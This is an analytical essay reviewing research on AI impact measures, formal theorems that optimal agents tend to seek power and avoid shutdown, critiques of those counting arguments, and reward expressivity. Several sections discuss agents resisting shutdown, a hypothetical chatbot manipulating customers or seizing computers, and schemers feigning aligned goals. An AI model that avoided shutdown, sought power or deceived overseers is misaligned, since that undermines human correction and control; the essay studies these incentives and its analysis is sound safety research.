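Attainable utility preservation therefore makes the choice of states part of the choice of goals, which may still be an improvement. The auxiliary goals don't have to be the right ones, as long as actions that make the right goals harder to achieve also make the auxiliary goals harder to achieve. Turner and colleagues expect this to happen often, because an agent that is better able to pursue one goal tends to be better able to pursue others. Turner later measured this common factor as POWER.

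### Tests in grid worlds and in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds with a few dozen states each. The agent had to do its task without causing a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner for good;
- bumping into a person;
- disabling its off switch;
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to be broken;
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

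The penalty was based on thirty random auxiliary rewards. The agent learned their values over 6,000 episodes, then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. It behaved well in all five worlds, compared with two for an ordinary learner and three for an agent using relative reachability.

This doesn't show that goals work better than states. Turner and colleagues attribute the failures of relative reachability to its baseline and to its ignoring gains, and they expect it to pass every test if both were changed. In a variant without planning, five random auxiliary rewards were enough. This is less surprising because the designers had already reduced each world to the positions of a few objects, so a random reward over those states almost always depends on where the crate is.

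*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The game has billions of states, far too many for an agent to learn the values of random rewards over all of them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) therefore used a learned encoding to build the auxiliary reward, in the following steps.

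1. An agent moved at random and collected 100,000 images of the game.
2. A neural network learned to compress each image into a single number, from which a second network tried to reconstruct the image.
3. That number became the only auxiliary reward, and an agent spent a million steps learning its value.
4. A new agent trained on the game's own reward minus the penalty for 3.9 million steps, or somewhat differently in the two harder tasks.

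The game rewarded the agent for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Side effects were changes to green patterns, which did not affect the reward. Turner and colleagues measured them by comparing the final green cells with those that would have been there without the agent. The table compares the method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the game's reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
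|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues also tried penalising changes to the state by counting the cells that differed from the start. In the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, this protected the green patterns well, but the agent earned less reward. In the fourth, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. This penalty counted moving a crate like any other change, even if the agent could put it back, whereas attainable utility preservation penalised such moves only lightly.

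The encoding considerably affected the agent's side effects. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random weighted sum of the image's pixels, side effects fell by about half in the task with randomly appearing cells but did not fall in the task of removing patterns. Longer encodings generally led to more side effects, perhaps because their values were harder to learn. Four or eight auxiliary rewards also gave poor results compared with one, although more rewards had helped in the grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not fully explain this. Results also varied with the randomly generated levels.

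So a single crude number was often enough to protect patterns that the agent hadn't been told to protect. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve. But the experiments kept the game's own division into cells, and the researchers chose to measure harm by green cells. The agent might have disturbed other things that this score didn't measure.

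### Whose options should the penalty protect?

In the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna worries most that impact measures used in the real world would mostly track things people don't care about. Random goals over detailed states would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, just as the random goals above mostly reward particular arrangements of shards. An agent that can't perceive molecules would avoid this problem, since it would treat states that differ only in those arrangements as the same. But people can't perceive some poisonous gases either, so giving the agent only human senses could hide real dangers from it.

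Describing states in finer detail also makes changes harder to reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most $k$ steps, the states' values differ by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.97$, the setting used in SafeLife, a change that the agent can undo in five steps shifts any value by at most 4.7 out of a possible 33. If the state records only a crate's position, this bound covers an agent that moves the crate and puts it back. If the state also records every air molecule, the agent never returns to the same state and the bound doesn't apply.

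Krakovna's remedy is to include goals such as having vases around, because breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve wherever the molecules end up. Daniel Filan doubts that this would save much work, because a workable impact measure would need a representation very close to the one people use to value outcomes, and anyone who had learned that representation could teach the AI human values directly. Krakovna expects a broad sample of things people care about to be easier to find than their full values. That seems plausible, since the sample doesn't need to rank outcomes correctly.

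AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) gives a reason to be more confident in arbitrary goals. Wentworth argues that most things in a large world are far from any given object, and that only a little information about the object travels that far. Most goals would therefore depend on this coarse information rather than on fine detail. This would help if the auxiliary goals concerned distant things, but it doesn't apply to goals that assign a separate random reward to every arrangement of shards. Wentworth also warns that an AI limited to low impact would avoid many things people want from it, such as making a new material in large quantities.

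Later work has mostly changed which abilities the penalty protects, or how strongly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), also by Krakovna and colleagues, rewards the agent for staying able to perform possible future tasks, but leaves open how to choose those tasks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of the penalty in a proof about agents that accept correction. The proof requires only that the auxiliary goals differ enough from the agent's other goals. That may be enough for the theorem, but it doesn't determine the size of the penalty. The random goals in the vase example were extremely varied, and under one description the penalty for breaking the vase was still only 0.01$\lambda$.

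*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the values $Q_i$ with any scoring functions the designers choose, and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur. The designers then have to specify which outcomes are undesirable. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options. It instead lets the agent pursue its objective only within a limit on harm to another party. The robot cook would then have to calculate what the vase's owner loses, which it can do only if its model includes both the owner and the vase.

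## Do most goals favour keeping options open, however the states are counted?

Attainable utility preservation relies on the idea that an agent better placed to pursue one goal is usually better placed to pursue others. So does instrumental convergence, a well-known claim about advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the claim, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as staying operational and acquiring resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a formal theory of instrumental convergence for MDPs, which depends on counting goals. In this theory, goals are reward functions, which assign a number to every state, so changing the list of states also changes the list of goals.

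### Counting goals by rearranging rewards

The theory describes a policy by where it takes the agent. Write $\mathbf{e}_s$ for a list of numbers, one per state, with a 1 for state $s$ and a 0 for every other state. The visit distribution of a policy $\pi$ from $s$ is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

which gives the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each entry by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. From Start, the delivery robot has three plans.

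| Plan | Start | Off | Room | Desk | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, then L | 1 | 0 | $\gamma$ | $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ | 0 |
| R, then R | 1 | 0 | $\gamma$ | 0 | $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ |

If the robot is patient ($\gamma$ close to 1), the entry for the final state is much larger than the others, so the best plan ends in the final state with the highest reward.

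The reward function from before gives 1 for Desk, 0.5 for Off and 0 for the other three states. There are 20 ways to arrange these five numbers among the five states. A patient robot should enter the room under 12 of them and shut down under 6. Under the remaining 2, all three final states have reward 0, so the robot's average reward per step is the same either way. In the theory, most goals favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

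The proof pairs up reward functions by swapping the rewards of two states. Suppose a reward function makes Off the best final state. If we swap the rewards of Off and Desk, Desk becomes the best, so the robot should enter the room. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so each function that favours Off has its own partner that favours the room. The functions that favour Off therefore can't outnumber those that favour the room. The functions that make Window the best also favour the room and aren't among these partners, so the room has a majority.

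The same argument applies to any permanent state when a patient agent could settle in at least two others instead. Designers often model shutdown as a permanent state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that patient agents tend to avoid it. In their example, the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of other places to settle. Turner and Tadepalli later improved on "at least half" in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They showed that in a small environment with shutdown and three other places to settle, at least three-quarters of the rearrangements make it optimal to avoid shutdown. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

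For less patient agents, whole visit distributions have to match, which is a much harder condition to meet. The robot passes through Room on the way to Desk but goes directly from Start to Off, so no swap turns the first row of the table into the second. If the modeller added a state called "Shutting down" between Start and Off, a swap would work, and the theorem would cover every discount rate. Whether the theorem covers a less patient robot therefore depends on whether the modeller gives powering down its own state.

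### POWER

The theory also measures how well placed an agent is at a given state:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The average is over reward functions $R$ drawn from a distribution that the modeller chooses. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

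Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. At Off, the robot collects Off's reward forever, so its POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. At Room, it can choose the better of Desk and Window, so its POWER is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3. Both figures hold for every discount rate.

This distribution is a convenient test case because rearranging the states doesn't change it, so anything that holds for most goals also holds for it. Other distributions can give the opposite result. For example, if Off is the only state that ever gives reward, then Off has the most POWER.

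An action can lead to more POWER without being optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, the second action is optimal twice as often as the first, because seeking POWER in this environment is usually a detour.

### The same robot, counted five ways

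If rewards are independent and uniform and the robot is very patient, each of the three final states in the plain model is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best with probability 1/3. Other descriptions of the same robot give different probabilities.

| Model | Probability that shutting down is best | POWER after L | POWER after R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five states | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
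| Desk and Window merged | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Log of the first two actions | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| $k$ versions of Off, and the robot chooses one after shutting down | $k/(k+2)$ | $k/(k+1)$ | 2/3 |
| $k$ versions of Off, and chance picks one | $1/4 + 1/(12k)$ | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The log's row is the case $k = 2$ of the row below it. When there are 98 versions to choose from, shutting down is best with probability 0.98.

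If the version is picked at random, adding more versions makes shutting down less likely to be the best choice. The expected value of shutting down is the average $A$ of $k$ draws. Desk and Window are both worth less than $A$ with probability $A^2$, and the mean of $A^2$ is $1/4 + 1/(12k)$. As $k$ grows, $A$ approaches 1/2 and the probability that shutting down is best falls to 1/4.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* derives the same limit in a more general setting. Gallow considers an agent with randomly sampled desires. How much it values each possible world is independent of how much it values the others, has the same average for every world, and is equally likely to fall any given distance above or below that average. If the agent has $n$ options and no two of them can lead to the same world, each option is best with probability at least $1/2^{n-1}$. For the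 robot's three plans, this minimum is 1/4.

Gallow also finds that such agents lean towards options that leave less to chance, at least if the desires follow a normal distribution. An option's score is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible outcomes, and a higher score means that less is left to chance. Shutting down scores 1 if Off is one state, but only $1/\sqrt{k}$ if Off is split into $k$ equally likely states. A modeller could therefore lower the score just by recording how a coin lands after the robot has shut down, even if nobody cares about the coin.

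The trouble comes from splitting one branch more finely than the others. If every final state has $k$ versions for the robot to choose from, shutting down is best with probability $k/3k$, which is still 1/3. The probability is also 1/3 if chance picks among the $k$ versions of each state. Uneven splitting can also strengthen the case for staying on. Suppose a working robot can leave the room in any of $m$ permanent arrangements, while shutting down leaves a huge number of details to chance. Shutting down is then best with a probability of about $1/2^m$, which is less than one in a thousand for ten arrangements.

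A bias towards more choices is also different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its available plans begin with a round of roulette, so random desires tend to favour playing, other things being equal.

An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, depends even more directly on the count of states. Turner and colleagues note that in a deterministic world it is the logarithm of the number of sensor states an agent can reach in a given number of steps. In two steps from Start, the robot can reach three states without the log and four with it. But the measure counts only sensor states, so a log that the robot can't read doesn't change it.

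The plain and logged models are bisimilar for every reward that ignores the log, so they have the same best actions for each such reward. They still give different answers because their goals are drawn differently. When each of the logged model's seven states gets an independent draw, the probability that all three versions of Off get exactly the same reward is zero, so the random goals include practically none of the plain model's goals. If the modeller draws one reward for Off and copies it to all three versions, the logged model gives the plain model's results again, with a probability of 1/3 and POWER values of 1/2 and 2/3. In general, if one model merges the states of another and the two are bisimilar for all the goals in question, they give the same POWER values and the same frequency with which each action is best, as long as the modeller carries the same distribution of goals across.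 Drawing an independent reward for each state in both models does not meet this condition.

### The argument between ofer and Turner

The log comes from an online argument between Turner and ofer, the commenter who gave the unread-blog example. That example was meant to show that POWER, when each state's reward is drawn independently, depends on arbitrary modelling choices. Once the state includes the blog, the diagram becomes a tree that branches the same way everywhere, and ofer concluded that all its states have equal POWER. In the robot's short tree, this is true of states reached at the same step.

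Turner first replied that a strange enough model can always produce strange results, and that most distributions agree about the obvious cases across a wide range of sensible models. Turner later replied with the argument about interfaces, under which a critic cannot simply split Pac-Man's "game over" screen into five googolplex states. But Turner accepted that if the agent's input format did distinguish that many endings, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die at once, because dying would offer so many choices.

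ofer replied that the problem doesn't require a contrived model. If the state includes the position of every atom, different sequences of actions will almost always lead to different states, so the state itself records what the agent did. In a deterministic world with reversible laws, one can work out all the agent's past actions from the present state, except where two actions have the same effect. A security camera filming the robot would also record its actions, on a smaller scale. ofer thought it made no sense that adding such a tiny record to a large and complicated world should make instrumental convergence vanish from it.

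Turner pointed out that once the robot has been destroyed, its choices no longer affect what the camera records, so the usual argument for avoiding destruction applies. The log, however, goes on recording choices whatever happens to the robot, which Turner considered supernatural. In response, ofer imagined a robot locked in a box, where its actions leave traces inside but change nothing outside. If the box is small enough, the robot is effectively dead, yet counting states gives it as many options as before. This example is harder to dismiss than the log because it involves nothing supernatural.

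Turner and ofer also disagreed about a sales chatbot. If the state is all the text so far, including any messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser, the chatbot can never lose an option. Turner concluded that most goals would then favour no particular messages. But ofer was thinking of one goal, the amount of money the customer pays. An optimal chatbot with that goal might manipulate people or take over computers to prevent interference. The two claims are compatible because Turner's is about most reward functions over texts, while ofer's is about a single reward function over the world.

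The argument then turned from states to goals when ofer proposed weighting each reward function by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues it, which would favour functions with short descriptions. Turner agreed that POWER can take any distribution, including ofer's, and that the goals people want to give machines have enough structure that instrumental convergence should still show up in practice. But Turner doubted that short descriptions would guarantee it, because many simple reward functions depend on the log of past actions, such as one that rewards a particular opening sequence. According to ofer, those simple functions are very few compared with all the functions that depend on past actions.

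Whether shutting down is best for most goals depends on how the goals are weighted and on the number of versions of Off. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the weight is on goals that treat all versions of Off alike, and the rest is on goals whose values are drawn independently for each version. With the two-action log, shutting down is best with probability $p/3 + (1-p)/2$, which is below 1/2 whenever $p$ is above 0. If the robot can choose among a practically unlimited number of versions, the probability is $p/3 + (1-p)$, which is below 1/2 only if $p$ is more than 3/4.

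Turner and ofer each made concessions. For many grid worlds, ofer accepted that POWER with independent draws may match the ordinary idea of power well, and that it should generally favour keeping one's influence wherever an agent can lose it. Turner accepted that the representation of states determines which reward functions exist, and that most goals in the logged model favour nothing in particular. They never agreed on what this last point means. Turner took it to mean that there is no instrumental convergence for goals over logged states unless one considers only certain kinds of goals, while ofer thought that counting goals this way misses something that is still there.

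I think ofer has the better argument on this last point, at least as an objection to independent draws. The interface determines which states a modeller should list for an existing system, but not how probable each reward function over those states is. Adding a log changes the answer only through those probabilities.

### Dreamland

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) bases an objection on adding extra versions of shutdown. In the original example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or a permanent shutdown state. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Within Dreamland, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room.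 The theorem then implies that, for most goals, entering Dreamland is at least as good as entering a room.

Thorstad sees two possible replies. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or defenders could hold that an intelligent agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a thousand dream states should count as roughly one, we can't conclude that agents would avoid shutdown just because it is a single state.

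The second reply looks right to me, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which holds for every distribution of goals. A defender can choose a distribution in which the dream states usually have similar rewards. By the calculation above, most goals still favour avoiding shutdown if such goals have more than three-quarters of the weight. But the defender then has to justify that distribution without the theorem's help.

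An agent must also know how to use the options available to it in a model. Turner and colleagues discuss an agent with $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, where each of two particular states can be reached by only one action. A learner that tries actions at random will almost never find either state. They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policies the agent knows. A robot that never learned its way around Dreamland would in effect leave its choice of dream to chance, and a large Dreamland would then be best with a probability near 1/4 instead of near 1.

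Thorstad also objects to counting rearrangements at all, since an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. The count would be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with rearranged values, but Thorstad thinks this is often implausible. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had these two values the other way round. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of rearrangements that give a crime the highest value from 1 in 2 to 18 in 24, but it does not make the person any more likely to have turned out a criminal.

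Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that giving every rearrangement equal weight is an assumption, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they suspect that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to find. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, because real tasks are often only partly observable and trained policies are rarely optimal. Thorstad points out that even a proof that agents avoid shutdown would not show that their goals are harmful, because an agent can seek POWER in order to save the whales.

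### The principle of indifference

Giving equal weight to every rearrangement applies the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on what counts as one possibility. D'Alembert, for example, treated two coin tosses as having three equally likely outcomes instead of four. Tossing coins many times would reveal his mistake, but an MDP does not include a process that produces goals, so it gives no basis for deciding whether Off should count as one case or a hundred.

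Similar reasoning appears elsewhere in debates about AI. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises one such argument, that training may produce AI systems that pretend to share people's aims while planning to gain power. The argument's premise is that these schemers could have a wide variety of goals, while other systems must have benign motives. The essay parodies this by using the same reasoning to conclude that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on anything new. Networks often do generalise, so the reasoning must be flawed, which the essay attributes to a misuse of the principle of indifference.

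The parody shows that a count isn't enough without some knowledge of how training selects among the possibilities. Counts can still be informative, though. In the grid-world tests of attainable utility preservation, a program generated the auxiliary goals by drawing an independent random reward for each state, so calculations like the robot's apply directly to those goals.

### Power over outcomes

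In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to assume less about both goals and environments. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome, and it maximises the expected value of a utility function over outcomes. Tarsney draws this function at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, no range of utility functions may have probability zero, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. The utilities need not be independent or uniformly distributed.

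An agent's power at a point in the tree is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can still bring about. Tarsney compares these sets in four ways.

| Position A gives more power than B if | A random agent offered A or B |
|---|---|
| A's lotteries include all of B's and more | is more likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's set, so that A allows a small shift in any direction | almost certainly chooses A |
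| A's lotteries include a rearranged copy of B's and more | is at least as likely to choose A |
| A rearranged copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's set | is more likely to choose A |

Entering the room gives the robot Desk, Window or any random mixture of them. Shutting down gives it only Off. Only the third comparison applies, because swapping Off and Desk turns the one lottery available after shutting down into one of those available after entering the room. With the log, each action can lead to either of two final states or any mixture of them. The two sets of lotteries are rearranged copies of each other, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either action. The prediction therefore still depends on how the modeller lists the outcomes, even under Tarsney's weaker assumptions.

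The first comparison needs no rearranging, but it still depends on how finely outcomes are described. Tarsney uses it to support the claim that survival is a convergent goal. An agent that survives can do nothing and, with some idealisation, get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. This works only if whether the agent survived isn't part of the outcome. Gallow, adapting Savage's terms, calls a decision grand-world if each outcome includes the act that led to it, so that two acts can never lead to the same outcome, as they can in a small-world decision. Gallow thinks grand-world decisions are the relevant ones, since a real agent might care about what it does as well as about what results. In such a decision, one act's lotteries can never include another's. Merging outcomes preserves inclusion between sets of lotteries, but splitting outcomes can destroy it.

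Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. With four outcomes, the proof compares two positions:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
- In the second, the agent can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

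An agent that Tarsney calls easy to please finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless, and gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent he calls hard to please finds one outcome perfect and three worthless, and gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. A distribution can put nearly all its weight on either type without favouring any particular outcome, so the three conditions don't determine which position a random agent is likely to choose.

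How easy an agent is to please depends partly on how the modeller lists the outcomes. Suppose the modeller had merged 97 outcomes into the one that the easily pleased agent finds worthless. When they are listed separately, the same agent finds 97 of 100 outcomes worthless, so it looks hard to please. It would still give up just as much to avoid them. But a modeller who treats all 100 outcomes symmetrically now groups it with agents that want any other set of three outcomes, including agents that value some of the 97 and not others.

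Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility would value nothing more than this power, whatever its goals. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are distinguished finely enough, but argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes only gradually as the available lotteries change.

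This is a good answer to ordinary uncertainty, because an agent that can get any outcome with probability 0.99 loses at most 1 per cent of the range of its utilities. The answer is less convincing when outcomes are finely divided. If every outcome includes a complete log of the agent's actions, then each choice between two actions rules out every outcome whose log contains the other one. An agent that could otherwise do anything would lose half of the remaining outcomes with every such choice. It would lose something it wants only if it cares about the log.

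## Does it matter whether goals concern states or whole histories?

An agent that cares about its log cares about its history, the whole sequence of its observations and actions, not only about the state it ends up in. The reward in an MDP, called a Markov reward, can depend only on the latest step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express.

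### Tasks that fit no reward on the given states

One way to specify a task is to list the acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues say a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the starting state and every other deterministic policy earns strictly less. They prove that no Markov reward does this for some tasks. One example is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. This task has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. In a shorter article with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) use the task of going all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the agent was already going, and its position doesn't show that.

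The smallest case has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between rooms A and B, playing a high or a low tone in each, and the task is to play different tones in the two rooms. If the state is just the room, a policy is a pair of tones, $x$ in A and $y$ in B. Its value from A is

$$V(x, y) = \frac{r(A, x) + \gamma\, r(B, y)}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

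One part of this sum depends only on $x$ and the other only on $y$, so whatever the rewards are,

$$V(\text{high}, \text{low}) + V(\text{low}, \text{high}) = V(\text{high}, \text{high}) + V(\text{low}, \text{low}).$$

The two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be better than both of the others.

Adding the last tone to the state solves this problem. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for the first tone, whichever it is, and 1 for every later tone that differs from the one before. A robot that alternates tones gets a discounted return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and any other robot gets less. Since the robot also alternates rooms, it plays one tone in A and the other in B. The same method works in the grid if the state includes the last direction.

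Even with finer states, a reward can't express every task. A task might require a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. A policy that differs only in that action leads to the same events, so even a reward on whole histories couldn't rank it lower.

Tasks that no reward can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues tested small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the policies in a set became less alike. A program can efficiently check whether a given task is expressible, because each requirement on the rewards is a linear inequality.

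### Rewards that remember everything

If a slightly larger state can express more tasks, the natural limit is a reward on whole histories. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from an agent's preferences among lotteries over histories. If these satisfy the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which rule out circular preferences among other things, there is a utility function $u$ on histories whose expected value the agent acts to maximise. Any such goal can then be paid out in instalments. The reward for a step $t$ after history $h$ is the change in utility,

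$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is $h$ followed by $t$. If the empty history has utility 0, the instalments add up to the utility of the whole history. The drawback is that someone has to remember the entire history to calculate each instalment.

A Markov reward exists only if the preferences satisfy one more axiom, which makes the utility of a history that begins with step $t$ take the form

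$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

Under this axiom, what has already happened may weaken a preference between two continuations but never reverse it. The robot with the tones violates it, because a low tone in B is better after a high tone in A and worse after a low one. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others resolved the two-state example in 2022 by constructing a new state.

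Another option is to keep the states and use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markov rewards together can pick out sets of policies that no single Markov reward can. The robot could collect one kind of point for high tones and another for low tones, and a policy would be acceptable if it earned some of each. According to Bowling and colleagues, however, such a goal violates at least one of the axioms.

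### Any behaviour is optimal for some goal

Being able to express every goal also has a drawback. Some writers on AI had argued that an advanced system would avoid inconsistent choices, since these waste resources, and would therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility. They expected such a system to be goal-directed, meaning roughly that it would steer towards certain outcomes across many situations and gather resources along the way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that acting as if maximising expected utility doesn't imply being goal-directed in this sense.

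Shah treats every action-observation history as a separate outcome. For any policy $\pi$, we can then define a reward function that gives the agent 1 at each step where it takes the action $\pi$ would take after that history, and 0 otherwise. A robot that follows $\pi$ gets the maximum reward at every step, so $\pi$ is optimal even if all the robot does is twitch. If episodes can end early, an agent might get more total reward by deviating once to prolong the episode. Setting the reward to 0 at every step after the first deviation prevents this.

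The construction works only if the utility function can depend on actions. Once the delivery robot has shut down, for example, L and R both leave it at Off, so no reward on the plain model's states can favour one over the other. When $\pi$ is memoryless, the construction doesn't need histories, because a reward of 1 for each state-action pair that matches $\pi$ is enough.

Saying that an agent maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless we also specify what the utilities are about. The usual demonstrations of irrationality leave this out too. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If the traveller wanted the trip itself, the airline hasn't exploited a circular preference. Shah concluded only that these theorems can't show that advanced AI would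 have goals, not that it would lack them.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace offers an account of such a connection, arguing that even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could make some behaviours more likely than others. Grace also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs that actually produce its behaviour, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function to fit it.

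Grace's example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to a \$7 one with morning classes, and then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays \$6 for less than it first had for \$5. An observer could conclude that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the program has separate internal preferences for membership, for a better membership and for money, and their relative strength shifts from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards. In that case, the program has a reason to change itself if it can, its designers have a reason to change it, and more consistent competitors have an advantage over it.

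Grace expects such corrections to change an agent's preferences only slightly. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a taste for one precise sequence of trades. It will then waste less and so pursue balls more effectively. An agent that has always valued red balls more on Tuesdays has nothing to correct. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to become consistent is, and points out that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

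This reply seems right about agents that already have preferences over things like money, points or clicks. But the coarse description of outcomes then comes from how the agent works, not from the theorem. Grace grants that the coherence arguments may not apply at all to a creature with nothing like preferences.

### The pixel-flipping environment

Turner's example shows how much the description of outcomes matters. An agent sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies", and its later choices have no effect on what it sees. In the version with four pixels, all white at the start, we can compare flipping pixel 1 first with flipping pixel 2 first.

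The comparison uses a sharper form of the swapping argument from the power-seeking theorems. Suppose the outcomes available after one action include $n$ separate copies of the set available after another. (In a deterministic environment, any set of the same size counts as a copy.) Across all rearrangements of a utility function, the original set and its $n$ copies are each strictly the best equally often, so the original is strictly the best in at most $1/(n+1)$ of the rearrangements. The action with more outcomes is therefore at least as good as the other in at least $n/(n+1)$ of them.

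Suppose first that utility depends on action-observation histories. A dead agent still picks one of four actions at each of the remaining 49 steps. Its actions don't affect what it sees, but they are part of the history, so it can choose among $4^{49}$ histories, as many as a living agent can. Here $n = 1$ and each action is at least as good in at least half of the rearrangements, so there is no tendency to stay alive.

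If utility depends only on observations, the dead agent has only one history left. The living agent still has $4^{49}$, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$, because each flip shows up in the next image. At least $4^{49}/(4^{49}+1)$ of the rearrangements, or nearly all of them, then favour staying alive.

For utility on states, Turner turns the environment into an MDP. Each state consists of the image, the step number and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its final state forever and maximises its average reward per step, so only the final state counts. A dead agent has one possible final state. Turner gives a living agent $2^4 = 16$, one for each possible image, and therefore a share of 16/17.

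That count is too high, because every step flips exactly one pixel. After 50 flips, the number of black pixels must be even, which is true of only 8 of the 16 images. The agent can reach all eight, since it can use up spare steps by flipping a pixel back and forth. The correct share is 8/9, which leaves Turner's ranking of the three cases unchanged.

| What utility depends on | Outcomes if pixel 1 comes first | Outcomes if pixel 2 comes first | Share for which pixel 2 is at least as good |
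|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | at least 1/2 |
| Observations | 1 | $4^{49}$ | at least $4^{49}/(4^{49}+1)$ |
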